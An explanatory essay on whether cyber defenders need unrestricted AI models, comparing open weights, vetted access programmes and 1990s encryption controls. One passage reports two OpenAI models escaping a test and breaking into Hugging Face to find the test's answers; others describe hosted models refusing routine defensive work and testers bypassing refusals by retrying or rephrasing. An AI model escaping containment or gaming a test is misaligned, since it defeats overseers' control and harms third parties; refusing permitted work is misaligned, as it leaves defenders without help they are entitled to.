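# Whether Defenders Need Unrestricted AI Models, and What the History of Encryption Controls Shows

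## What "unrestricted" means and who the defenders are

AI models can now find security flaws in software, write programs that exploit them, and write fixes. Companies and governments have responded by limiting who may use the strongest models and for what. Some security practitioners object that these limits hold back defenders, the people who protect systems, while attackers find ways around them. The dispute became pressing in 2026. In April the AI company Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Also in June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off two newer models. In July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that commercial models had refused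 to help it analyse a break-in. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, argued for open AI before the UN Security Council in September, as covered in Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026). A run of critical flaw disclosures followed, which some called "Black October". Lambert's *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) described it as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise.

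### Four meanings of "unrestricted"

People who call for unrestricted models may mean a model that does not refuse security work, weights that anyone can download, access without vetting, or freedom from government licensing. These properties are separate, and in 2026 there were examples of each without at least some of the others.

A model can comply with nearly every security request and still be tightly controlled. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the model completed 95% of a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. But the model runs on OpenAI's servers, and only approved users can access it, after an identity check and under monitoring. Access to its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, is also restricted. CyberScoop's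 *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports extra identity requirements and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when a user asks for something high-risk.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training, and whoever has them can run the model. Some developers keep the weights private and sell access to a hosted model. Others release open-weight models, whose published weights anyone can download, run and modify. Open-weight models may still refuse requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally declined tasks in AISI's tests. Most of these were in reverse engineering, which means working out what a finished program does without its source code.

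Publishing a model's weights gives people access without vetting, since nobody checks why they download them. But a company can also offer access without vetting while keeping the weights private. In June, Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards and did not release the weights. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), the system passed requests about certain high-risk topics in cybersecurity or biology to an older model.

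Anthropic needed no government's approval to choose its April partners, because the US framework for vetting new models dates only from June. Mythos Preview was free of government licensing, but it was still closed to almost everyone. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that later in June OpenAI was limiting its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, and that OpenAI objected to this becoming "the long-term default". A user may therefore need approval from the company, the government, both or neither.

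Not everyone in the debate wants all four freedoms together. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that closed models should make strong cyber capabilities widely available while keeping monitoring and abuse detection. Saxe also wants American companies to release more open weights, but for separate reasons, so someone could accept either proposal and reject the other.

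### Who the defenders are and what they do

Defenders are a mixed group. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which sets out the entry rules for the company's vetted-access scheme, lists company security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, maintainers of open-source software, individual researchers, and bug bounty hunters, who look for flaws in return for rewards. It also includes firms and in-house teams that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, which covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Only organisations can apply for the tier that allows exploit development, which excludes lone researchers who write exploits to prove that a flaw is real. Defenders also differ in how much money they have. When Anthropic (2026) launched a programme of free security scans for open-source projects,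 it described severe resource shortages among both infrastructure defenders and the open-source community.

Their work falls into four main tasks.

The first is finding flaws. OpenAI's account of one that GPT-5.6-Cyber found in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, gives an idea of what a finder has to work out. V8 skipped a safety check when it converted certain values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could come out as an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number to pick an item from a list, V8 could assume that the item lay within the list and leave out the check that would have caught the error. The program could then read or overwrite memory belonging to other objects. Google's engineers needed to understand this chain of steps to repair V8. An attacker would need the same chain, plus a second flaw to break out of the enclosure that contains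 such damage. (GPT-5.6-Cyber found the second flaw as well.)

Then someone has to write the fix, test it and install it. The surest way to test a fix is often to attack the repaired system. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who requests a working exploit to check a repair. The flaw is in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, and React's developers had disclosed it in December 2025. The default GPT-5.5 refuses and offers substitutes such as a version scanner. For a vetted user, the same model writes the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. It still refuses to run the exploit against a live address, which only the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber does. Installing fixes is ordinary administration and takes no attacking skill, but it is urgent because attackers can sometimes work backwards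 from a published fix to the flaw.

Analysing malware means taking a malicious program apart to learn what it does, how it spreads and how to detect it. An analyst who can explain how a program evades antivirus software knows most of what they would need to write one that does the same.

The last task is reconstructing an intrusion, which means establishing when the intruder got in, which passwords and keys they touched, and which traces are decoys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) points out that responders who want an AI model's help have to show it the attacker's own commands and exploit code. A request full of attack code looks much like a request from an attacker.

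Anthropic has published how it classifies such requests for Fable 5. It treats patching, log analysis, incident response and reverse engineering malware as benign. Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, exploit development and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Ransomware, sabotage and writing malware are prohibited, though Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection. For the high-risk class, Anthropic says the difference between legitimate and harmful use is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". A model cannot reliably determine that from text alone, so vetting tries to establish it in advance.

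### Kinds of safeguard

Developers use several layers of protection to prevent misuse of a hosted model. Refusal training adjusts the model's weights until the model declines harmful requests. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes a request filter, or classifier, as a separate, smaller AI system that watches the exchange and blocks it when it detects something dangerous. Providers also monitor how customers use the model, sometimes after the fact, and can close accounts in response.

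A refusal looks much the same to a defender whether it comes from a filter or from the model's training, but the remedy differs. OpenAI tested several versions of its models on its set of advanced requests. The general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with every safeguard on. When OpenAI removed the filters, as it does for users of its lower vetted tier, the figure rose only to 2.0%, because the model was still trained to refuse. Retraining had a much larger effect. The earlier GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the requests, and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%. All of the requests came from the offensive end of security work, so the results don't measure how often the general model refuses routine tasks such as reviewing code.

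Anthropic sets its classifiers to block dangerous requests and what it calls a safety margin of probably harmless requests around them. It made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A wider margin lets fewer attacks through but blocks more honest users.

Most of these safeguards are lost once a developer publishes the weights. Filters, monitoring and account bans all depend on controlling access to the model. A company that hosts an open-weight model can still apply them to its own customers, but not to anyone who runs a private copy. Refusal training remains because it is part of the weights, but AISI notes that people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily, and its testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals by trying a few more times. The developer also can't undo the release later, because other people already have copies.

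### Encryption, keys and export licences

Advocates of open models often compare today's limits with the US controls on encryption in the 1990s. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a number whose length is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A computer can try the keys one after another, so a rule about key length in practice determines who can read the message. A 40-bit key has $2^{40}$ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and a home computer in 2004, testing a million keys a second, could try them all in just under two weeks. The same machine would need roughly $10^{25}$ years to try every 128-bit key, the length that later became standard in web browsers.

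An export licence is a government's permission to send goods, software or technology to a foreign country or person. In the early 1990s the US State Department generally let companies export commercial encryption with 40-bit keys, but longer keys usually required a case-by-case licence. Many companies therefore sold a weakened version abroad, known as export-grade encryption. Encryption is dual-use, like the security skills of an AI model, because it protects a bank's customers and a criminal's messages equally well.

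### Necessary or merely useful

Much of the dispute is about what "need" means. Losing something useful makes defence slower or more expensive, but defenders need something only if losing it would make some part of defence impossible or too late to matter. There is plenty of evidence that restrictions make defence slower or more expensive, and people often present it as evidence that defenders need what was restricted.

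Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), for instance, announces a vetting scheme and says that defenders "need access to the best tools". The need there is for capability, which Anthropic plainly thinks vetted access can provide. OpenAI quotes the technology chief of SpecterOps, a security firm, who reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had not resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. This is a customer's testimonial in a product announcement. Even if it is typical, it would show only that a capable model with few refusals is very useful, not that anyone needs open weights or unvetted access, since SpecterOps had neither. Even Hugging Face, which advised defenders to keep a capable model ready on their own machines, added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

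Defenders need open-weight models only if the alternatives fail at some task that matters. The obvious alternative is a hosted model with vetted access. OpenAI said in May that the version of GPT-5.5 for vetted users could handle "the vast majority of legitimate defensive workflows". That estimate comes from the company selling the service. Three months later, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic warns that even approved users may find legitimate work blocked.

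Time pressure and confidentiality could make an unrestricted model necessary rather than just useful. Anthropic aims to decide applications for its lowest tier within two days and for the next tier within two weeks, and says that decisions for the second are running late. This doesn't hurt a security team that applied months ago, but a team that first applies on the morning of a break-in may get its answer after the damage is done. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, and some defenders cannot share logs containing live passwords with an outside company. Those defenders need a model that runs on their own machines, even if a hosted model for vetted users would rarely refuse their requests.

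## The case for openly available models

People who argue for open models think that urgent and confidential cases are common in security work. They say that any organisation may be attacked without warning, and that the attacker's model won't refuse anything. Some of them, though, would be satisfied with a hosted model that refused less.

### Equal tools, without asking permission

After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, Clément Delangue argued that attackers already use AI agents that ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes him as saying that hosted models may refuse to examine malicious code during an incident, or flag the account of the person asking. Open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". He also thinks open release is the fastest way to get these capabilities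 to everyone, "not just the biggest companies".

His company had taken this position before the break-in. In April, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) described software security as a race to detect a flaw, verify it, coordinate the response and get the patch to everyone who runs the software. With closed software, a single vendor handles all four stages, and nobody else can step in if that vendor is slow. Hugging Face also argued that Mythos's results came from the whole system around the model, including computing power and purpose-built software, and that smaller models inside expertly built systems might do as well for less money. If so, many defenders would gain more from a model they can adapt than from the most powerful one.

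Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, came round to a similar view. In April he wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) that giving trusted teams extra time with Claude Mythos was "a reasonable trade-off". In June, in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* (Willison, 2026), he endorsed an argument by Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security. Researchers had found that Fable 5 refused to review code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code. Moussouris replied that defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

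In July, Willison (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the intrusion was the "strongest case yet" that unequal access to models harms software security. Fable 5 had declined even to proofread the post, while Chinese open-weight models appeared to have no such restrictions. Willison concluded that limits meant to make people safer might be "having the opposite effect". This position is more cautious than Delangue's. Willison describes a risk that a developer could reduce by making hosted models refuse less.

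### Privacy, permanence and reach

Defenders who cannot send their logs to an outside company can run an open-weight model on their own machines. When Hugging Face did this, neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left its environment.

Advocates also value openly available models because no provider or government can take them away. The US government's June order led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for all users worldwide, including defenders. Gioino (2026), in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, reports that five Democratic senators warned that customers abroad "will plan around that uncertainty", for example by adopting Chinese models. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes mixed reactions among allied governments to Washington's demonstration that it could cut off access immediately.

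Nobody can take back a model that a defender has already downloaded, but its developer can stop releasing new versions. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Gioino that there were early signs of a debate in China about denying foreigners the most advanced models. If China did this, a company that relies on Chinese models would keep the versions it had but get no updates. Open weights therefore protect defenders from suddenly losing a tool, but not from gradually falling behind as attackers get better ones.

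The argument about reach is that no list of approved organisations can anticipate the next victim. Siddharth Yadav, writing for ORF Middle East, an arm of the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, notes that American companies limit their most cyber-capable models to a few hundred approved organisations. Hugging Face was not on Anthropic's list when it was attacked. The intruders were two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test and gone looking for the test's answers, which no one choosing organisations to protect would have foreseen. OpenAI later invited Hugging Face into its own programme, but Yadav points out that this does nothing for whoever is attacked next.

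This objection is strong against invitation lists but weaker against a scheme that any organisation can join in advance, which only has to admit victims before they need access, without predicting who they will be. Yadav doubts that such a scheme will admit organisations in most of the world in time. He expects that a hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to defend itself with whatever tools are public, and he concludes that most countries should build their national cyber defence on open models.

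A model that is free to download still needs expensive hardware to run. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether a small organisation without a large server had any options. Another replied that four small AI workstations could run the model Hugging Face had used. That may be cheap for a bank, but not for a volunteer who maintains an open-source library. Yadav's proposal that countries pool their capacity for testing models would help with only part of this cost.

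The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, objects to any system in which a company or regulator picks who gets access. It argues that access tiers "pick winners and losers" and that small organisations usually lose. Anthropic's early partners were mostly large, well-known companies, and many of the same companies were among OpenAI's first vetted users. R Street expects AI developers to be harmed too. If officials decide which models reach the market, a developer has reason to spend money on lawyers and lobbyists instead of on improving its product, and large firms can afford this more easily than startups.

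The last argument is that open weights help researchers make AI itself safer. Researchers who have a model's weights can look at the calculations inside it, retrain it, and test how easily someone could strip out its safeguards, while users of a hosted model see only its answers. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August, argues that a broad community can find weaknesses in open models and develop protections for them. The signers admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace. Their argument gives safety researchers a good reason to want some capable open-weight models, but it doesn't show that they need the strongest model available or that every defender needs the same access.

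### Different demands under one banner

R Street wants "open and market-based access" to the best models, but it does not ask developers to publish weights. A company could provide that access by selling a hosted model to any customer. The June letter from security professionals asked for something similar. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the group, led by Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, wanted the government to lift its restrictions on two Anthropic models, both hosted.

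David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House on technology, opposes refusals, licensing and limits on open weights, mostly because he thinks they would make the United States lose its lead over China. After Hugging Face's disclosure he wrote that "the guardrails actually impaired defensive security" and that American models should not refuse tasks that Chinese models perform. A few days earlier he had attacked proposals for federal agencies to approve models before release. He was reacting to the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that had beaten the leading American ones in some coding tests. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports his view that "permissionless innovation" won America the internet and could win it AI, with the government "addressing risks in a targeted way". In August he also defended open models, arguing that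 restrictions would not stop Chinese laboratories (Benzinga, 2026).

Joshua Saxe, who led AI security work at Meta, makes separate cases for hosted and open models. He wants strong hosted models to be widely available partly because they can be monitored. He argues that attackers will avoid a service whose staff watch for abuse and close accounts, while defenders have little to fear from it. A monitored model is therefore more useful to defenders than to attackers, but this advantage disappears when anyone can run a private copy.

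Saxe argues for American open weights largely because of supply-chain risk. Companies increasingly let AI models run commands on their servers, so whoever trained the model has some influence over what happens there. He asks readers to imagine that 80% of AI use in liberal democracies ran on models indirectly controlled by the Chinese government, and compares this to a China-controlled Windows whose workings nobody could inspect. Downloading the weights doesn't remove the danger, because nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code, and a hidden behaviour might appear only in rare circumstances. Saxe wants American laboratories to release stronger open models that could replace Chinese ones. He accepts that attackers would benefit "in the shadows" but considers the supply-chain risk much greater.

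Chinese models already have a large share of the open market. The venture capital firm a16z says that 80% of developers who build with open-source AI tools use Chinese ones. Its study with OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to different models, put open Chinese models at as much as 30% of all AI use in some weeks of 2025. Bresnick attributes their popularity to their being cheap and easy to adapt, which suggests American open models would have to compete on price as well as ability.

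Saxe's supply-chain argument conflicts with the views of some of his allies. Brian Williamson, a consultant writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), wants governments to accept open models from China and calls opposition to them misguided protectionism. Yadav likewise treats Chinese models as a practical foundation for other countries' defences. Saxe's argument would still hold if every hosted model stopped refusing security work, because it is about who makes the models that everyone uses.

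The chipmaker Nvidia supports open models, but not without restrictions. In July it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of companies that share open security tools. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* calls open models "defensive assets, not liabilities" but also says that defenders need the best closed models. Nvidia asks that strong safeguards and clear rules against misuse accompany openness.

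### Commercial interests

Many of these advocates would profit from what they recommend. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and Nvidia sells chips to the companies that run them. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that a company's business model helps predict its position. Akamai's statement that defenders "cannot wait for third-party closed platforms to give permission to act" appears next to an offer to sell them AI computing. Saxe recently co-founded a company, Abundant Security, according to an interview with ChinaTalk. Williamson's consulting clients have included technology companies, and a16z invests in technology startups.

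Revenue doesn't fully explain who signed the open-weights letter, since Google and OpenAI both signed and sell mostly closed models. Forlini (2026) suggests in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that OpenAI may be worried about the government dictating which models companies can offer. Anthropic, which did not sign, sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest on the other side.

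### The case as five premises

None of these advocates sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together, it has five premises:

1. **Attackers have comparable models, or soon will.** The open letter that Stamos organised puts Chinese open-weight models "only months behind" the best American ones. Williamson argues that restrictions can at best delay determined attackers. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, attributes a similar belief to the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.
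2. **Hosted models fail at essential defensive work.** They refuse it, or defenders cannot send them the data. This is Delangue's main complaint.
3. **Vetting cannot repair this.** Yadav says that lists miss the next victim, and R Street that they favour large firms.
4. **Wide release helps defenders more than attackers.** R Street imagines a bank and an attacker with the same model. The bank can scan its own source code from the inside and close a flaw for good, while the attacker can only exploit what remains open. Saxe adds that defenders have more people and more computing power, and that skilled attackers could already break into almost any organisation without AI, so they have less to gain from it.
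5. **The encryption controls show that restriction fails.** Saxe, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, cites the encryption disputes of the 1990s together with later arguments over security tools such as Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits. He says that people raised the same fears each time and that the case for letting defenders have the technology proved correct. He would support locking down a model if the evidence pointed that way.

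The claim that open models are necessary depends on the premises about hosted models and vetting. The premise about attackers' models also matters because it explains why defenders can't rely on slower human analysis instead.

To argue that open models are useful rather than necessary, an advocate needs to show only that they would do some defensive work more cheaply, quickly or privately than hosted models. This is a weaker claim about hosted models than an argument for necessity requires, and the advocate can make it without discussing encryption or who gains more overall.

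Neither conclusion settles whether developers should publish the weights of their strongest models. Hugging Face managed with a model that was already public, and attackers can download whatever defenders can. Advocates of publication can argue that defenders gain more from it than attackers do, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the opposite "at least as likely" in remarks that Forlini quotes. They can also argue that restriction doesn't keep the capability from attackers, so any harm it does to defenders brings no benefit. The encryption comparison supports this second argument. But if restriction delays attackers by even a few months, advocates have to show that the delay is worth less than what defenders lose by waiting.

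The claim that attackers have caught up also creates a problem for the advocates. If open-weight models nearly match the best hosted ones, restricting the hosted ones achieves little, but it also does defenders little harm, because they can download the same open models. R Street cites tests in which small open models found some of the flaws that had made Mythos famous, and a bank outside Anthropic's programme could use those models too. Advocates could reply that an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw while a defender has to find nearly all of them, so a slightly weaker model could be enough for the attacker but not for the defender. That would be a reason to give more defenders the strongest models, which a company can do without publishing any weights.

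## The case for giving vetted defenders the strongest models first

People who favour vetted access also want defenders to have the strongest models, but they want developers to keep those models on their own servers, check who uses them, and give defenders access before the general public.

### The head start

Who gets a strong model first matters even if everyone gets it eventually, because attackers and defenders can use it to find the same flaws in a program. If the program's maintainers find a flaw first and users install the fix, the flaw will be gone by the time an attacker gets an equally good model. If both sides get the model on the same day, attackers can exploit the flaw while the maintainers are still writing and testing a fix.

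In April, Anthropic said it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public so that the maintainers of important software could fix as many old flaws as possible before other developers had similar models. It expected that to happen before long, and thought some of those developers might not deploy their models safely. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

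OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar case in *The Defender's Window* a few weeks after his company's models broke into Hugging Face. He wrote that OpenAI had limited its cyber capabilities to trusted defenders to give them an advantage, and that open-weight models had since come within a few months of the frontier. He therefore thinks the head start is short but could lead to more lasting security improvements. OpenAI is training models to write more secure code, and he expects models to help prove mathematically that programs are secure, which would leave fewer flaws for anyone to find if this works.

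The idea is older than either programme. Shaun Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, recall that they coined the term "differential access" in a 2025 report. It means shaping access to AI so as to widen the gap between what defenders can do and what attackers can do. They had proposed small coalitions between AI developers and "keystone defenders" such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all three of which later joined Project Glasswing. They compare restricted access to a lockdown in a pandemic, which buys time to make and distribute a vaccine but cures nobody. They also list its costs. It delays the benefits of new models, makes developers' claims hard for outsiders to check, and divides organisations into haves and have-nots. (The US encryption controls created a division of this kind when they made an exception for banks.)

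### Monitoring and the option to reverse

Two other arguments for vetted access would hold even if the head start were very short. The first is that a provider can monitor approved users. Anthropic retains data from its strongest security model for 30 days by default so that it can check for misuse, according to the model's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. If Anthropic sees a violation, it can narrow or withdraw the user's access. Anyone who abuses the model also risks being traced, because Anthropic has already checked their identity.

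Monitoring works less well if the attacker is using someone else's account. Cory Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, complains that access rules bind only defenders, since attackers will use stolen accounts, leaked models or foreign software. Ondrejka is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and he declares a commercial interest in wider access. But he concedes that the controls exist because the danger is real, and that vetting does not remove it, because an intruder can steal an approved user's credentials. The companies therefore check an applicant's login security as well as its identity. Short-lived keys also limit the damage, since a stolen key is much less useful if it expires within a week than if it works for years.

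The other argument is that a developer can widen a restricted release later but cannot recall published weights. That is a good reason to start with a restricted release when nobody yet knows how much harm a model could do. But lifting the restriction later does not undo all of its effects. A hospital that loses patient records through a flaw it could have found with the model does not get them back when the model becomes available. The case for restriction is therefore strongest in the first months and weakens as the delay goes on, especially if few defenders have access in the meantime.

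Anthropic has always described the restriction as temporary. On 2 June, it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of a model like Mythos. A week later it released Fable 5, which avoided this problem by blocking most dual-use security work. The public received the model's general abilities about two months after the first partners, but unvetted defenders were still waiting for the security abilities that mattered most to them.

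### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself chose the first members of Glasswing. At launch they were 11 large organisations, including Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits to scan their own code and open-source code.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, bringing the total to roughly 200. Many of the new members worked in power, water, healthcare or communications. Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that NATO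 and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, also received access.

In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the highest tier of its Cyber Verification Program, which takes applications. Some criticisms of the original invitation list therefore don't apply to this larger program.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI relied on applications for access from early on. Its scheme began in February alongside a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refused less security work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the new model could reverse engineer software. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful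 cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

Since August the scheme has had two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gives approved users a general model with fewer refusals. Brockman calls it GPT-Daybreak-Blue, but the name refers to this arrangement, not to a model with special security training. On Amazon's cloud, for example, the underlying model is GPT-5.6 Sol. Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for security work.

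An applicant describes its organisation and the work it wants to do. OpenAI then weighs the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and how much the applicant could strengthen security more broadly. A paid contract doesn't guarantee approval. After approval, an administrator must switch on access for particular people or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user must also turn on a setting. Without these steps, the model refuses as many requests as it would for anyone else. Since September, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that proves the person logging in is the account's owner.

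Approval for Blue reduces refusals on some OpenAI models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on the newest ones. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red, and individuals cannot apply for Red. An independent researcher who passes OpenAI's checks can therefore face the same restrictions on the strongest general model as an unvetted customer.

The strictest rules apply to the model released in November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. Red organisations need separate approval to use it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model's cyber capability Critical, up from High for the previous version.

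### The Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic instead gives all three tiers of its programme access to its strongest security model, Mythos 5.2, but allows a different range of work in each tier.

For the lowest tier, Defense Access, Anthropic asks an individual for a passport or other official photo ID, and sometimes a live selfie. An organisation must give its legal name, address and registration number, and state that it uses multi-factor login and replaces its access keys at least every seven days. From 15 December it must also use phishing-resistant login and can no longer use long-lived keys.

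Red Team Access is for professional attackers who work with the owner's permission. It adds background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Applicants must also prove that they do this work. A testing firm can do so with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a flaw to the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A smaller firm with neither can apply if it has been registered for a year, has at least two certified testers, and can supply a client reference or a recent test report.

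Specialized Access covers attack tests on systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews applications for this access together with the US government and allows up to 25 users per organisation.

The tiers as they stood in the autumn compare as follows.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main work allowed | Models with fewer refusals | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
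| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking flaws | Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 | Two days |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, exploit development | The same | Two weeks, running late |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Attack tests on critical infrastructure | The same | None |
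| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Incident response, malware analysis, testing fixes | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | None published |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised attack tests, vulnerability research | All of OpenAI's general models listed for Blue, newer ones such as GPT-6.2 Astra, and GPT-5.6-Cyber | None published |

Anthropic prohibits some requests in every tier, including those for extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage. OpenAI forbids approved users from testing any system without the owner's permission.

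### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Whether the head start is worth its drawbacks depends on how many flaws defenders fix before it ends. Companies that repair their own code have had the best results. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report published in May, says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with a weaker model. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and considered 400 of them serious.

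Work on open-source software has gone much more slowly. Anthropic scans the software with its own models, then outside security firms reproduce many of the findings and write reports for the maintainers. Some maintainers ask for the findings without this check. By 2 November, according to Anthropic, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. The outside firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 94% of them. Maintainers of 680 projects had received 5,087 reports and, as far as Anthropic knew, had patched 629 of the reported flaws, about one in eight.

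In May, Anthropic had explained a similarly low figure, 75 patches for 530 serious flaws, partly by saying that it was early and many more patches would come soon. Many did, but the number of reports grew just as fast. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the later one includes minor flaws. Still, the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of people, which Anthropic also cited in May. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. Once a patch is published, it protects users only if they install it.

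The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic's answer is a public ledger where it publishes a hash for each finding, a digital fingerprint computed from the private report. When Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that nothing has changed. This proves that Anthropic didn't invent the finding afterwards, but not that the flaw was real or serious.

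Patrick Garrity checked the ledger after nearly five months for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). He counted 202 fixes, while Anthropic claimed 421 in its summary. He also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. Anthropic's reviewers had found a milder version of this problem in May, when they confirmed the high rating for 62% of the flaws they checked. The partners' total of more than 10,000 serious flaws may be similarly inflated if it relies on Claude's ratings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that some of its totals fell in November because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates.

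OpenAI put more of its effort into repairs. Its open-source project, Patch the Planet, pays security researchers to check findings, remove duplicates and test patches before they reach the maintainers. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists 1,885 issues across 65 projects, with 661 patches written and 458 accepted, or about one accepted patch for every four issues. The projects had agreed to take part, which probably helped, but the result suggests that paying people to write fixes matters at least as much as finding more flaws.

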